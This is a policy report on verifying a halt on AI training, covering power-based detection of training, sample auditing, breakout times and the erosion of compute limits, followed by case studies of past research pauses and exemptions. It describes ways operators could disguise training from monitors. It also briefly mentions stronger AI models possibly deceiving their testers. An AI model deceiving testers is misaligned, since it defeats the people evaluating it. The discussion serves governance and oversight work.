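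During a large training run, thousands of chips compute for a moment, exchange results, and start again, so a site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no steady rhythm, because customers' requests arrive at irregular times and need different amounts of work. Three studies from 2026 used differences like this to detect training.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used measurements that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, to detect AI training. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised cases. The method adds almost no computing overhead, but the measurements are reported by the operator's software, so the operator could forge them.

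Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. An inspector could own the probe and would not have to trust the operator's software. But someone would have to install probes inside the servers and guard them, and the team tested only one chip.

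A meter on the cable that supplies a whole site would be much easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the simulated meter still detected at least 87% of disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, the disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model to the same standard, and at worst multiplied it by 3.7.

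A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at every compliant site. Inspectors would have to rely on the slower daily result or investigate constantly. Other work with a regular rhythm can also set off the alarm. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, so the method needs a trial at one before any government depends on it.

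Simpler tests are less promising. A cloud company might notice a customer who uses thousands of chips for weeks, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a state controlling a whole site could split one large job into many that look harmless.

Reinforcement learning makes detection even harder because so much of it is inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Power readings could correctly show that a site was mostly running models while the company used the output to improve them.

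### Auditing a sample of the work

To enforce more detailed rules, inspectors would need to know what each job was. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes to record everything and audit a small random sample:

1. Devices on the network cables make a digital fingerprint of the data passing between servers. The inspector gets the fingerprint, and the operator keeps the data.
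2. The inspector later chooses some records at random, and the operator has to produce the originals. If the operator has altered them, they will not match the fingerprints.
3. A sealed computer system re-runs those jobs and reveals only an agreed result, such as whether an approved model did the work.

Inspectors can detect a forbidden run by checking a small sample of records. If the run leaves 100,000 false records and inspectors check one record in 10,000, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. This assumes that all the data passes through the recording devices, so guards and regular checks of the cabling would still be necessary.

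The system exists only as a design. Cankaya wants it to be installed in existing data centres within weeks or months and to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors. One unsolved problem is how to respond to a mismatch, which could come from cheating or a hardware fault. If inspectors excuse too many mismatches, they could miss cheating, but if they treat every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse.

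Cankaya also argues that it isn't enough to know a site's total training computation, or how it divides its chips between training and inference. This would make Larsen and Dean's cap on research computing hard to check, since an inspector would have to know what each job was for.

Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025) concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Secure monitoring built into chips may take longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop versions that could resist a capable state, plus time to make or refit the chips. A government that restarted AI work in early 2027 could use registers, inspectors, cameras and slow cables immediately, but would have to treat automatic detection of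 training as experimental.

### People inside the company

Whistleblowers can report what meters can't detect, such as the purpose of a run or a second set of records. The draft agreement would cancel any confidentiality contract that stopped them from reporting a violation, forbid retaliation, and offer them and their families asylum. Its drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview a large share of them.

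In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A law imposing a halt could offer similar rewards for reporting forbidden training. Such rewards would probably work best in a company with hundreds of people on each project, and worst in a secret state programme whose staff could go to prison for talking.

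Outside evaluators can do some of the same work without anyone risking their career. They can read code, question staff and test models, so they are well suited to checking rules about abilities or purposes. In 2026 outside testers found gaps in one company's internal monitoring, so inspectors should not rely on a company's own logs.

### How quickly could a permitted site break the limit?

Detection can't stop a forbidden training run that finishes before anyone can respond. The time such a run would take, called breakout time, is the computation it needs divided by the combined speed of the available chips. An H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a real training run, roughly 40% of its maximum at standard precision. Sixteen H100s do 6.4 × 10^15, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years. The table gives the same calculation for larger sites,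 with Scher and colleagues' view of whether intelligence agencies could find them.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Could agencies find a secret site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | Very difficult |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months | Probably |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Yes |

The limit of 16 chips looks reasonable on these figures. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years to reach the 10^24 limit, instead of five, because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic, but either is long enough to discourage most people. A hidden site with 1,000 chips is more worrying, because it could exceed the 10^24 limit in a month and might escape notice.

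Large inference sites are easy to find, but they could break the limit within hours. A site with 100,000 chips, open only to serve customers, could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. It could pass the draft's lower limit for further training of an existing model, 10^23 FLOP, in 42 minutes. If a challenge inspection required 24 hours' notice, the site could complete three full runs before inspectors arrived. The site-wide power meter might also be too slow, because it needs a day to catch most disguised training.

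These are minimum times, because the operator would need the training data and software ready, and a site built for inference may not have fast enough connections between its chips. Breaking the 10^24 limit once would not be a disaster, since people are already using much larger models. A run of 10^26 FLOP is more dangerous, and would take the site 29 days. If disguising it required as much extra computation as in Kimpson's small experiments, the run would take 8 to 15 weeks. Inspectors watching continuously would have time to stop it.

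Governments can therefore leave large inference sites running if they monitor them day and night, keep the connections between chips slow, and decide in advance who may cut the power. Monthly visits would be almost useless, because the chips at one site could perform 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. Dividing those chips among ten unconnected sites would increase the time to three days at each site, but inspectors would then have ten sites to monitor.

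A government that can't meet those conditions would do better to keep most of the chips switched off. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving them in use shortens breakout time. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories, a state that wanted to cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose the riskier course because they want to preserve the benefits of existing AI and expect inspection to work.

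### A fixed limit gets weaker every year

A compute limit becomes less protective over time even if everyone obeys it. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after three years a training run at the limit will produce a model that would take 3³ = 27 times as much computation today. Sixteen unmonitored H100 chips could then take 67 days, instead of five years, to match a model that requires 10^24 FLOP today. To restore the original protection, governments would have to lower the unmonitored limit from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one.

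The true rate may well be higher. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. At tenfold, a run at the limit after three years would match one that used 1,000 times as much compute at the start. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of about ten by comparing individual models, but it had so little data that it calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a median of 16 and a weighted average of about 60.

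The most recent comparison, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), includes lower figures. One is 3.2 times a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8), but it is based on the falling price of running models, not the cost of training them. Another, based on language models up to 2023, is 2.7 times a year, which means the computation needed for pretraining halved every 8.4 months.

Algorithmic progress might also slow under a limit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured efficiency gains to a few changes that help large training runs far more than small ones. In runs of only 10^16 FLOP, the gain over ten years may have been only 20-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that if computation had stayed fixed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every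 8. At that rate, a limit would weaken about sevenfold in three years. But 10^18 FLOP is a millionth of the draft's limit, so these results are only a rough guide to what would happen just below it.

Better data could keep progress fast, and Ho thinks it may explain much of the improvement so far. Companies can use a strong model to produce training data for a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training computation. If a restart allows inference on today's best models, developers can keep using them to produce training data, and the cap on training will become less effective sooner than it would under a full halt.

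A government should therefore plan for more than a threefold change each year, and test models trained just below the limit to see how fast their abilities are rising. Even if the change were only threefold, the government would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to hold those abilities steady. If it instead doubled the limit each year as part of a gradual restart, the combined increase would be sixfold each year, or 216-fold after three years.

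The draft agreement lets the head of its technical body lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, the United States or China could restore the old limit by refusing to approve the change.

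## What happened when earlier pauses on research were lifted in stages?

Biologists have twice halted promising research for fear of starting an epidemic, and both times some of the work resumed while the rest remained on hold. The first halt, in 1974, covered certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique for moving genes from one species into the cells of another. American officials then relaxed the limits in stages until most of the field was exempt. The second, in 2014, covered experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Officials lifted it after three years and imposed a broader one in 2025.

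### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes both. The first involved putting genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that lacked it. The second involved joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy when they divide. The committee urged caution with other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop using it.

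The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most experiments could go ahead behind suitable barriers while a few should still wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, spent the next 16 months turning the agreement into guidelines. It issued them on 23 June 1976, and they were stricter than the Asilomar scientists had proposed, according to its announcement (NIH, 1976).

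Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes how the guidelines matched each type of experiment to two kinds of barrier, physical and biological. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where researchers worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets. Biological containment meant using bacteria that were unlikely to survive an escape. Most researchers used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and some riskier experiments required versions that sunlight or bile would kill. The guidelines still prohibited some experiments, including work with genes for powerful toxins and any deliberate release of an altered organism.

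NIH could enforce these rules only on the laboratories it funded. Other federal agencies soon adopted them. Congress considered at least a dozen bills to cover private companies but passed none. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says regulators compelled companies to comply. Talbot, who wrote much closer to the events, describes their compliance as voluntary.

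Some cities went further than NIH. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a moratorium on P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT. Unlike NIH's rules, the moratorium had an end date, six months away. The council asked a board that included a nurse, an engineer and a heating-oil dealer to study the risks. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the work proceed under NIH's rules with a few additions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

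### How NIH relaxed the rules

NIH had promised frequent revisions but had no procedure for making them. Donald Fredrickson, its director at the time, thought the guidelines clearly needed revising within six months. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalls that they barely changed for two and a half years while NIH held hearings, defended itself in court and negotiated with its parent department. Under the procedure added in the December 1978 revision, anyone could propose a change, NIH published it for comment at least 30 days before a meeting, an advisory committee voted in public, and the director made the final decision. NIH then changed the rules about every three months. The table gives the main steps. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982) attributes them to a growing belief that people had exaggerated the risks.

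| Date | Change | Reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, and full exemption for those NIH considered safest | Experts had concluded that K-12 was harmless and that the first rules were too strict |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many K-12 experiments, which researchers now had to report only to a local committee | Further evidence that K-12 was safe |
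| November 1980 | Lower containment for other host cells, and less paperwork | The same reassessment of risk |
| July 1981 | Exemption for K-12 and a few other hosts | A request from members of the local committees |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, with the remaining prohibitions replaced by a requirement for approval in advance | A review prompted by a proposal to make the rules voluntary |

About 80% of studies used K-12, so the 1981 exemption freed most of the field from the guidelines five years after NIH issued them.

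### Was this erosion or learning?

People who see the relaxed rules as an erosion of safeguards can cite the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who objected that NIH was regulating research it also paid for. Money was also at stake, especially after the Supreme Court ruled in June 1980 that companies could patent engineered organisms. The historian Susan Wright has argued that officials overstated what scientists had agreed on at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. The experts there thought E. coli K-12 could not become a germ that causes epidemics, but some still worried about other hazards, such as its passing new genes to hardier bacteria.

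NIH also relaxed the rules before it had a full programme for testing the risks. It issued its plan for one in September 1979, nine months after the first big revision. One important test was already under way, in which NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. Opponents sued to block this test as well, and lost. The live bacteria did not infect the mice, a result that supporters of looser rules stressed. Critics stressed that some forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when the scientists injected them directly.

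The evidence for learning is stronger. Fredrickson concedes that the molecular biologists who drafted the first rules should have consulted specialists in infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to start an epidemic. By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm. In 1981 two scientists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the rules voluntary and ending all penalties. In February 1982 the advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions that received NIH money.

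On balance, the relaxations seem mostly to reflect learning, though the first relied more on expert judgement than on experiments. The main changes that Talbot lists after 1978 all loosened or simplified the rules, and NIH had no fixed date on which it had to review whether it had loosened them too far.

The ban on deliberate release lasted longest in practice. In 1983 NIH approved a field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost, but a judge blocked it the next year because the agency had not properly assessed the environmental effects. The first authorised tests took place in California in April 1987. By then one company had injected the bacteria into trees on its roof without permission, and the government had fined it.

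Some researchers moved their work to avoid the rules. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene took its experiment to Porton Down, a British military research site, because the American rules required P4 containment. The experiment failed because rat DNA contaminated it. A rival group connected with the company Genentech succeeded first by building the gene chemically instead of copying it from human cells, which brought the work under lighter rules. Whether an experiment was forbidden or restricted depended partly on where the DNA came from, so researchers could avoid the limits by changing their method.

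### The pause on making viruses more dangerous

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Flu scientists agreed in January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Work then resumed in countries where the authorities had decided the conditions for doing it, but anyone with American funding had to wait for new US rules.

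The US government announced a wider pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at its own laboratories. It stopped new federal funding for "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, on three kinds of virus, and asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS, a severe respiratory disease. Nearly half of the halted projects had therefore restarted before the pause ended.

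NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, and a committee in its parent department began to review the riskiest projects one at a time. In its first five years it reviewed only three. It saw only the projects that funding agencies sent, and they did not have to send a project unless they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create or use an enhanced pathogen able to cause a pandemic. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, complained that the department had not explained what that phrase meant.

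A case from the pause itself shows why the wording mattered. In 2016 NIH decided that a project on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, run by the American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, was outside the pause. It told the group to stop if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH said in 2021 that one altered virus had made mice sicker than the original did and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. (These viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have started the pandemic.)

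In May 2024 the government published a broader policy, to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and a replacement policy within 120 days. NIH stopped taking applications for such work, and in June it said it would not consider requests for exceptions. The replacement was due on 2 September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason to miss the deadline. The replacement appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

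| Rule | What it covered | Exceptions | End date or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, October 2014 | Work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or easier for mammals to catch through the air | The head of the funding agency could allow urgent work for public health or national security | None, until a new policy existed |
| Case-by-case review, December 2017 | Enhanced pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably and cause severe disease in people | Tracking natural viruses and developing vaccines did not count as enhancement | No end date |
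| Suspension, May 2025 | Dangerous changes to any infectious agent or toxin | NIH accepted no requests | None, until a new policy and review body existed |
| Policy, July 2026 | Seven outcomes, including greater spread and resistance to treatment, if they could seriously harm society | None for forbidden work, but a review body can clear doubtful projects | Review at least every four years |

### Where the virus rules stand now

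The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) permanently bars federal money for the class of research it forbids. Projects that might fall into that class can restart only if an independent body finds that they do not. The body normally decides within 90 days, and it can also audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers have declared harmless. A scientist or institution that makes a false declaration can lose all federal funding for biology for up to five years.

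The definition is hard to apply because it depends on whether a result "could" have serious consequences. *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, said the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. It also reports that about half of the 40 projects paused since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Tuberculosis researchers often breed drug-resistant bacteria to learn how a medicine works, and resistance is one of the seven outcomes. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said the government should pay for safer laboratories instead of prohibiting the work.

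NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the paused projects can restart once NIH has issued its own instructions and the review body exists. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue those instructions in one place and 180 in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. In mid-November 2026, 18 months after the suspension began, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate: Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed the projects as paused.

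Meanwhile, NIH has restarted related work under a narrower limit. In October, it revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said this ban conflicted with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

All of these rules depend on federal money, so scientists can avoid them by finding another funder. In 2022 Boston University combined parts of two COVID-19 strains and infected mice with the result. It said it had not needed NIH's permission because it had paid for the experiments itself. The 2026 policy partly closes this gap by requiring institutions with federal biology funding to report similar work that others pay for. It only "strongly" encourages institutions without such funding to adopt equivalent checks, and according to the policy,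 stopping private research would take a new law. The policy also stops American money from supporting biology in countries such as China, but research there can continue, and American officials will know less about it.

The policy does not restrict purely computational work unless it involves a country or institution on a list of concerns. A company may therefore use AI to design a more dangerous virus without breaching the funding ban, but a federally funded laboratory could not then build it. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group to monitor this area.

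### How far the comparison with AI goes

Public funders had more power over biologists than they have over AI companies. A university laboratory that defied NIH could lose its grants, but OpenAI and Anthropic pay for their training runs from sales and investment. A government would need a law to impose similar rules on them, and the recombinant DNA case suggests that legislators may not easily agree on one. The government could also set conditions on its own purchases of AI, though a company with enough other customers could refuse them.

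The other big difference is that small experiments reveal less about the dangers of AI. NIH could give altered bacteria to mice in a sealed laboratory and learn something useful about thousands of other experiments, because K-12 was much the same in every laboratory. Small experiments on AI can show how easily a filtered model relearns what its developer removed, but they are a poor guide to whether a stronger model will deceive its testers. An exemption for K-12 covered roughly the same risk in 1985 as in 1981, whereas an exemption for AI models that use less than a fixed amount of computation covers more capable models every year.

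In this respect AI is closer to the virus research. Researchers can't be sure how easily an enhanced flu virus would spread among people unless they make one, and even then they have to test it in ferrets, which are an imperfect guide. This may help explain why the virus rules have swung between lax and strict, while the recombinant DNA rules loosened fairly steadily as evidence came in. Politics has also affected the virus rules, since the argument over the origin of COVID-19 did much to bring about the 2025 suspension.

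The comparison is more useful for deciding how to write the rules. NIH's first guidelines had problems because people from one discipline drafted them and nobody had planned how to change them. If AI researchers wrote most of the rules for a halt, they could make the same mistake about fields such as banking or disease, and a delay of two and a half years would be far more serious in AI, where models change within months. NIH's later procedure, with public proposals, open votes and small changes every few months, would suit AI better if regulators also used it to tighten limits. NIH is now preparing to widen its rules, half a century after it began to relax them. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biological hazards in NIH-funded laboratories, including natural germs, while reducing paperwork for low-risk work.

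## Did the exemptions in past bans grow or shrink?

Officials loosened the limits on biological research some time after imposing them. Many other bans have had exemptions from the first day, and yearly counts exist of what people did under some of those exemptions. Exemption creep occurs when exemptions grow in number, size or duration until the ban restrains little. If bans suffer from it, the counts should rise. In the five cases here, some counts rose, but one fell to zero.

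### Scientific permits for whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits under a treaty, agreed to stop commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. The treaty still allowed each member government to issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. Each government chose how many whales its permits covered, and the treaty required it to process the carcasses where practicable, so the meat could be sold. The commission's scientists could criticise a permit but not block it.

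Japan's fleet took 1,941 minke whales in the Antarctic in 1986/87, its last commercial season there. The next season it returned under a research permit and took 273. The IWC's *Total Catches* lists the catches from later seasons, and the table adds up Japan's permit catches for selected years.

| Year (Antarctic season starts late that year) | Antarctic | North Pacific and Japanese coast | Total |
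|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 273 | 0 | 273 |
| 1995 | 440 | 100 | 540 |
| 2005 | 866 | 377 | 1,243 |
| 2010 | 173 | 272 | 445 |
| 2013 | 251 | 224 | 475 |
| 2014 | 0 | 196 | 196 |
| 2015 | 335 | 185 | 520 |
| 2018 | 334 | 306 | 640 |

Japan's catch under the exemption more than quadrupled in 18 years. Japan had rarely used the exemption while commercial whaling was legal. According to WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*, it took 840 whales under permit in the 31 years before the moratorium, or about 27 a year. From 1987 to 2019 it took about 17,600, or roughly 550 a year. The catch jumped in 2005 with a new Antarctic programme that doubled the target for minke whales and added fin whales. Protest ships that chased the fleet caused much of the later fall.

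Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in May 2010. The ICJ's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) records that in March 2014 the judges ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside the research exemption. According to ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)*, they accepted that the programme broadly involved scientific research but found that the evidence did not justify its design and implementation. By then the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced very few scientific papers. Japan killed 794 whales in the Antarctic in the four seasons between Australia's application and the judgment.

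The court ordered Japan to revoke its permits and grant no more "in pursuance of that programme" (Koh 2014, *ICJ Rules in Case Concerning Whaling in the Antarctic*). Japan obeyed, and killed no whales in the Antarctic the next season. It then designed a different programme with a much smaller target and resumed whaling there in 2015. That October it also stopped letting the court hear disputes about marine life.

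Japan left the IWC in June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It stopped whaling in the Antarctic, and by 2022 its yearly catch had fallen to 270 whales, less than half the 640 it had taken under research permits in 2018. Leaving the treaty, which ended Japan's use of the exemption, therefore saved more whales than the court case did, though mainly because few people in Japan still bought the meat.

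Iceland and Norway also used exemptions. Iceland took about 90 whales a year under research permits from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). Norway had formally objected to the moratorium, so the treaty allowed it to continue whaling. Its commercial catch rose from 157 minke whales in 1993 to 736 in 2014, and had fallen to 581 by 2022.

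This is the clearest case among the five of an exemption growing, but the moratorium still greatly limited whaling. Japan's largest permit catch in the Antarctic was about a sixth of the 4,969 minke whales that Japan and the Soviet Union together killed there in the last commercial season. An exemption for safety research in an AI halt could grow in the same way if each company could decide for itself which of its training runs counted as research.

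### Methyl bromide: one exemption that vanished and one that stayed

Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil before planting, damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the layer, required developed countries to end production and imports by 2005, and developing countries by 2015. A country could then ask for a "critical-use" exemption, usually for one crop in one region. The country had to show that growers had no technically and economically feasible substitute and could not rely on existing stocks, and that it was researching alternatives. An expert committee examined each request, and the treaty's members agreed on an exempt amount for a single year.

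The exemptions looked excessive at first. American use of the chemical had already fallen to 30% of its 1991 level by 2003, according to PAN North America, a group that campaigns against pesticides. Yet for 2005, the first year of the ban, the treaty's members allowed the United States 9,553 tonnes, or 37% of the 1991 figure of 25,528 tonnes given in *Other Regulatory Information*, an archived American page on the chemical. The amounts also grew during negotiations. Down To Earth (2004) reported that the members had granted developed countries another 2,600 tonnes for 2005, on top of more than 12,500 tonnes agreed in March 2004. At the time, American companies held about 13,000 tonnes in stock.

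An observer in 2005 could reasonably have called the system exemption creep. The table shows what happened next, using figures from *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) by TEAP, the panel of technical and economic experts that advises the treaty's members. The totals include developing countries from 2015, when their own ban began.

| Year | Tonnes allowed | Year | Tonnes allowed | Year | Tonnes allowed |
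|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 2012 | 1,261 | 2019 | 117 |
| 2006 | 13,418 | 2013 | 611 | 2020 | 89 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 2014 | 484 | 2021 | 70 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 2015 | 745 | 2022 | 44 |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 2016 | 658 | 2023 | 53 |
| 2010 | 3,867 | 2017 | 290 | 2024 | 3.9 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2018 | 245 | 2025 | 2.9 |

From 2005 to 2014 the total fell by 97%, or about a third each year, mostly because countries asked for less rather than because their requests were refused. They asked for 18,704 tonnes for 2005 and got 86% of it, and they asked for 484 tonnes for 2014 and got it all. Growers had switched to other fumigants, to steam, or to growing plants without soil, and a government that wanted another year's exemption had to explain why its growers could not do the same. The committee also started from the last approved amount, and members had agreed to avoid increases except in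 unforeseen circumstances.

The last few tonnes took much longer to eliminate. Australia's allowance stayed between 28 and 30 tonnes from 2015 to 2023. Canada's stayed at 5.261 tonnes from 2015 to 2020, all for strawberry nurseries on Prince Edward Island, where the province did not permit the main alternative fumigants because of groundwater concerns. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) confirms that the island's 2.85 tonnes for 2025 was the only critical-use exemption left in the world. Canada cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil in June 2025, according to *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025), and no country asked for an exemption in 2026.

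The figures cover only the amounts countries were allowed to use, so they leave out some actual use. TEAP thinks unreported stocks may amount to about 1,000 tonnes, so some growers may have continued without requesting an exemption.

The same treaty has a second exemption for methyl bromide, which lets countries use it to kill pests in traded goods, such as logs and fruit, for quarantine or just before shipment. Countries don't need approval, and the treaty sets no cap or end date. TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) puts this use at about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, roughly 20% less than a few years earlier but slightly more than in 2023. It now accounts for nearly all reported use that releases the gas, and concentrations in the atmosphere have stopped falling.

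The looser quarantine exemption has also covered uses that would have fallen under the stricter critical-use exemption. The United States is the only country that classes soil treatment for nursery plants as quarantine use. It reported up to 1,476 tonnes for this purpose in 2009, while other countries had to apply for critical-use exemptions or stop.

A shortage of substitutes explains some of the difference between the two exemptions, because an importing country may insist on methyl bromide, as India does for logs from Uruguay. But TEAP lists several pre-shipment treatments that work at least as well and are safer. New Zealand cut its quarantine use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024 by tightening its own rules, although part of the drop came from fumigating logs on arrival in India instead of before export. The treaty gave other countries no reason to do the same.

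### Emergency permits for banned insecticides

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that farmers often apply as a seed coating, and they can harm bees. The European Union banned outdoor use of three of them in 2018, and in January 2020 it did not renew its approval of a fourth. EU law still let a member state authorise a banned product for up to 120 days to counter a danger to crops that the state could not contain by any other reasonable means.

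Each authorisation had an end date, but a government could issue another the next year, and nobody limited the total. The campaign group PAN Europe's *Banned pesticides still in use in the EU* counted 236 emergency authorisations for 14 banned substances between 2019 and 2022. Neonicotinoids made up 47.5% of them, or about 112. The count combines all four years, so it shows heavy use of the exemption but not whether use was rising.

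The EU's food safety agency (EFSA) and PAN Europe disagreed about whether sugar beet farmers had alternatives. EFSA's *Neonicotinoids* examined 17 sugar beet authorisations that 11 countries issued for 2020 and 2021, and judged all of them justified, either because no substitute was available or because pests might become resistant to the existing ones. PAN Europe's *Neonicotinoids* called this a blank cheque and said that chemical and non-chemical alternatives existed. EFSA was judging whether farmers had another product to use that season, while PAN Europe was arguing that farmers would never change how they grew beet as long as governments kept renewing the permits. The methyl bromide case gives PAN Europe's argument some support.

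What counted as an emergency was also a legal question. Epstein, Chapron and Verheggen (2022), in *What is an emergency?*, point out that the definition can matter a great deal because it determines when people may do something otherwise illegal. Aphids spread disease in beet fields in many years, so a government that treats every bad forecast as an emergency can make a temporary permit almost permanent.

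The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this on 19 January 2023 without having to define what counts as an emergency. It ruled that member states could not use the emergency rule to override an express EU ban on treated seeds. Two Belgian associations had brought the case to challenge six authorisations, according to Agence Europe's *Belgium condemned for misuse of emergency derogations for pesticides banned in EU*. France's agriculture minister dropped plans for a third year of permits, and the country's highest administrative court revoked the permits for 2021 and 2022, according to the Conseil d’État's *Neonicotinoids*, though farmers had already sown the seed by then.

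The ruling did not end all the exemptions at once. At least eight countries had already issued permits for 2023, according to the British Agriculture Bureau's *Neonicotinoids in the EU Spotlight*. The European Commission (2023) held a meeting that February because member states wanted to know what would happen to existing authorisations. The judgment also left the emergency rule in place for banned products not covered by such an express prohibition.

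The United Kingdom had left the EU, so the ruling did not bind it. Four days after the ruling, the UK government allowed the neonicotinoid thiamethoxam on English sugar beet for the third year in a row, according to The Wildlife Trusts' *UK government allows ‘emergency’ use of banned bee-harming pesticide* (2023). An independent panel of experts had advised against this, according to CHEManager's *UK Exempts Farmers from Bans on Neonics* (2023). The UK approved the product again in 2024 and refused it in January 2025, after a change of government.

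One good feature of the British permits was that farmers could use the treated seed only if a forecast made early in the year predicted that disease would infect more than a set share of the crop. In 2021 the threshold was 9%, and a cold winter kept the forecast just below it, so nobody used the permit. The forecast passed the threshold in each of the next three years, but the government made the condition stricter each time it granted a permit, raising the threshold to 19% in 2022, 63% in 2023 and 65% in 2024.

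### Underground nuclear tests

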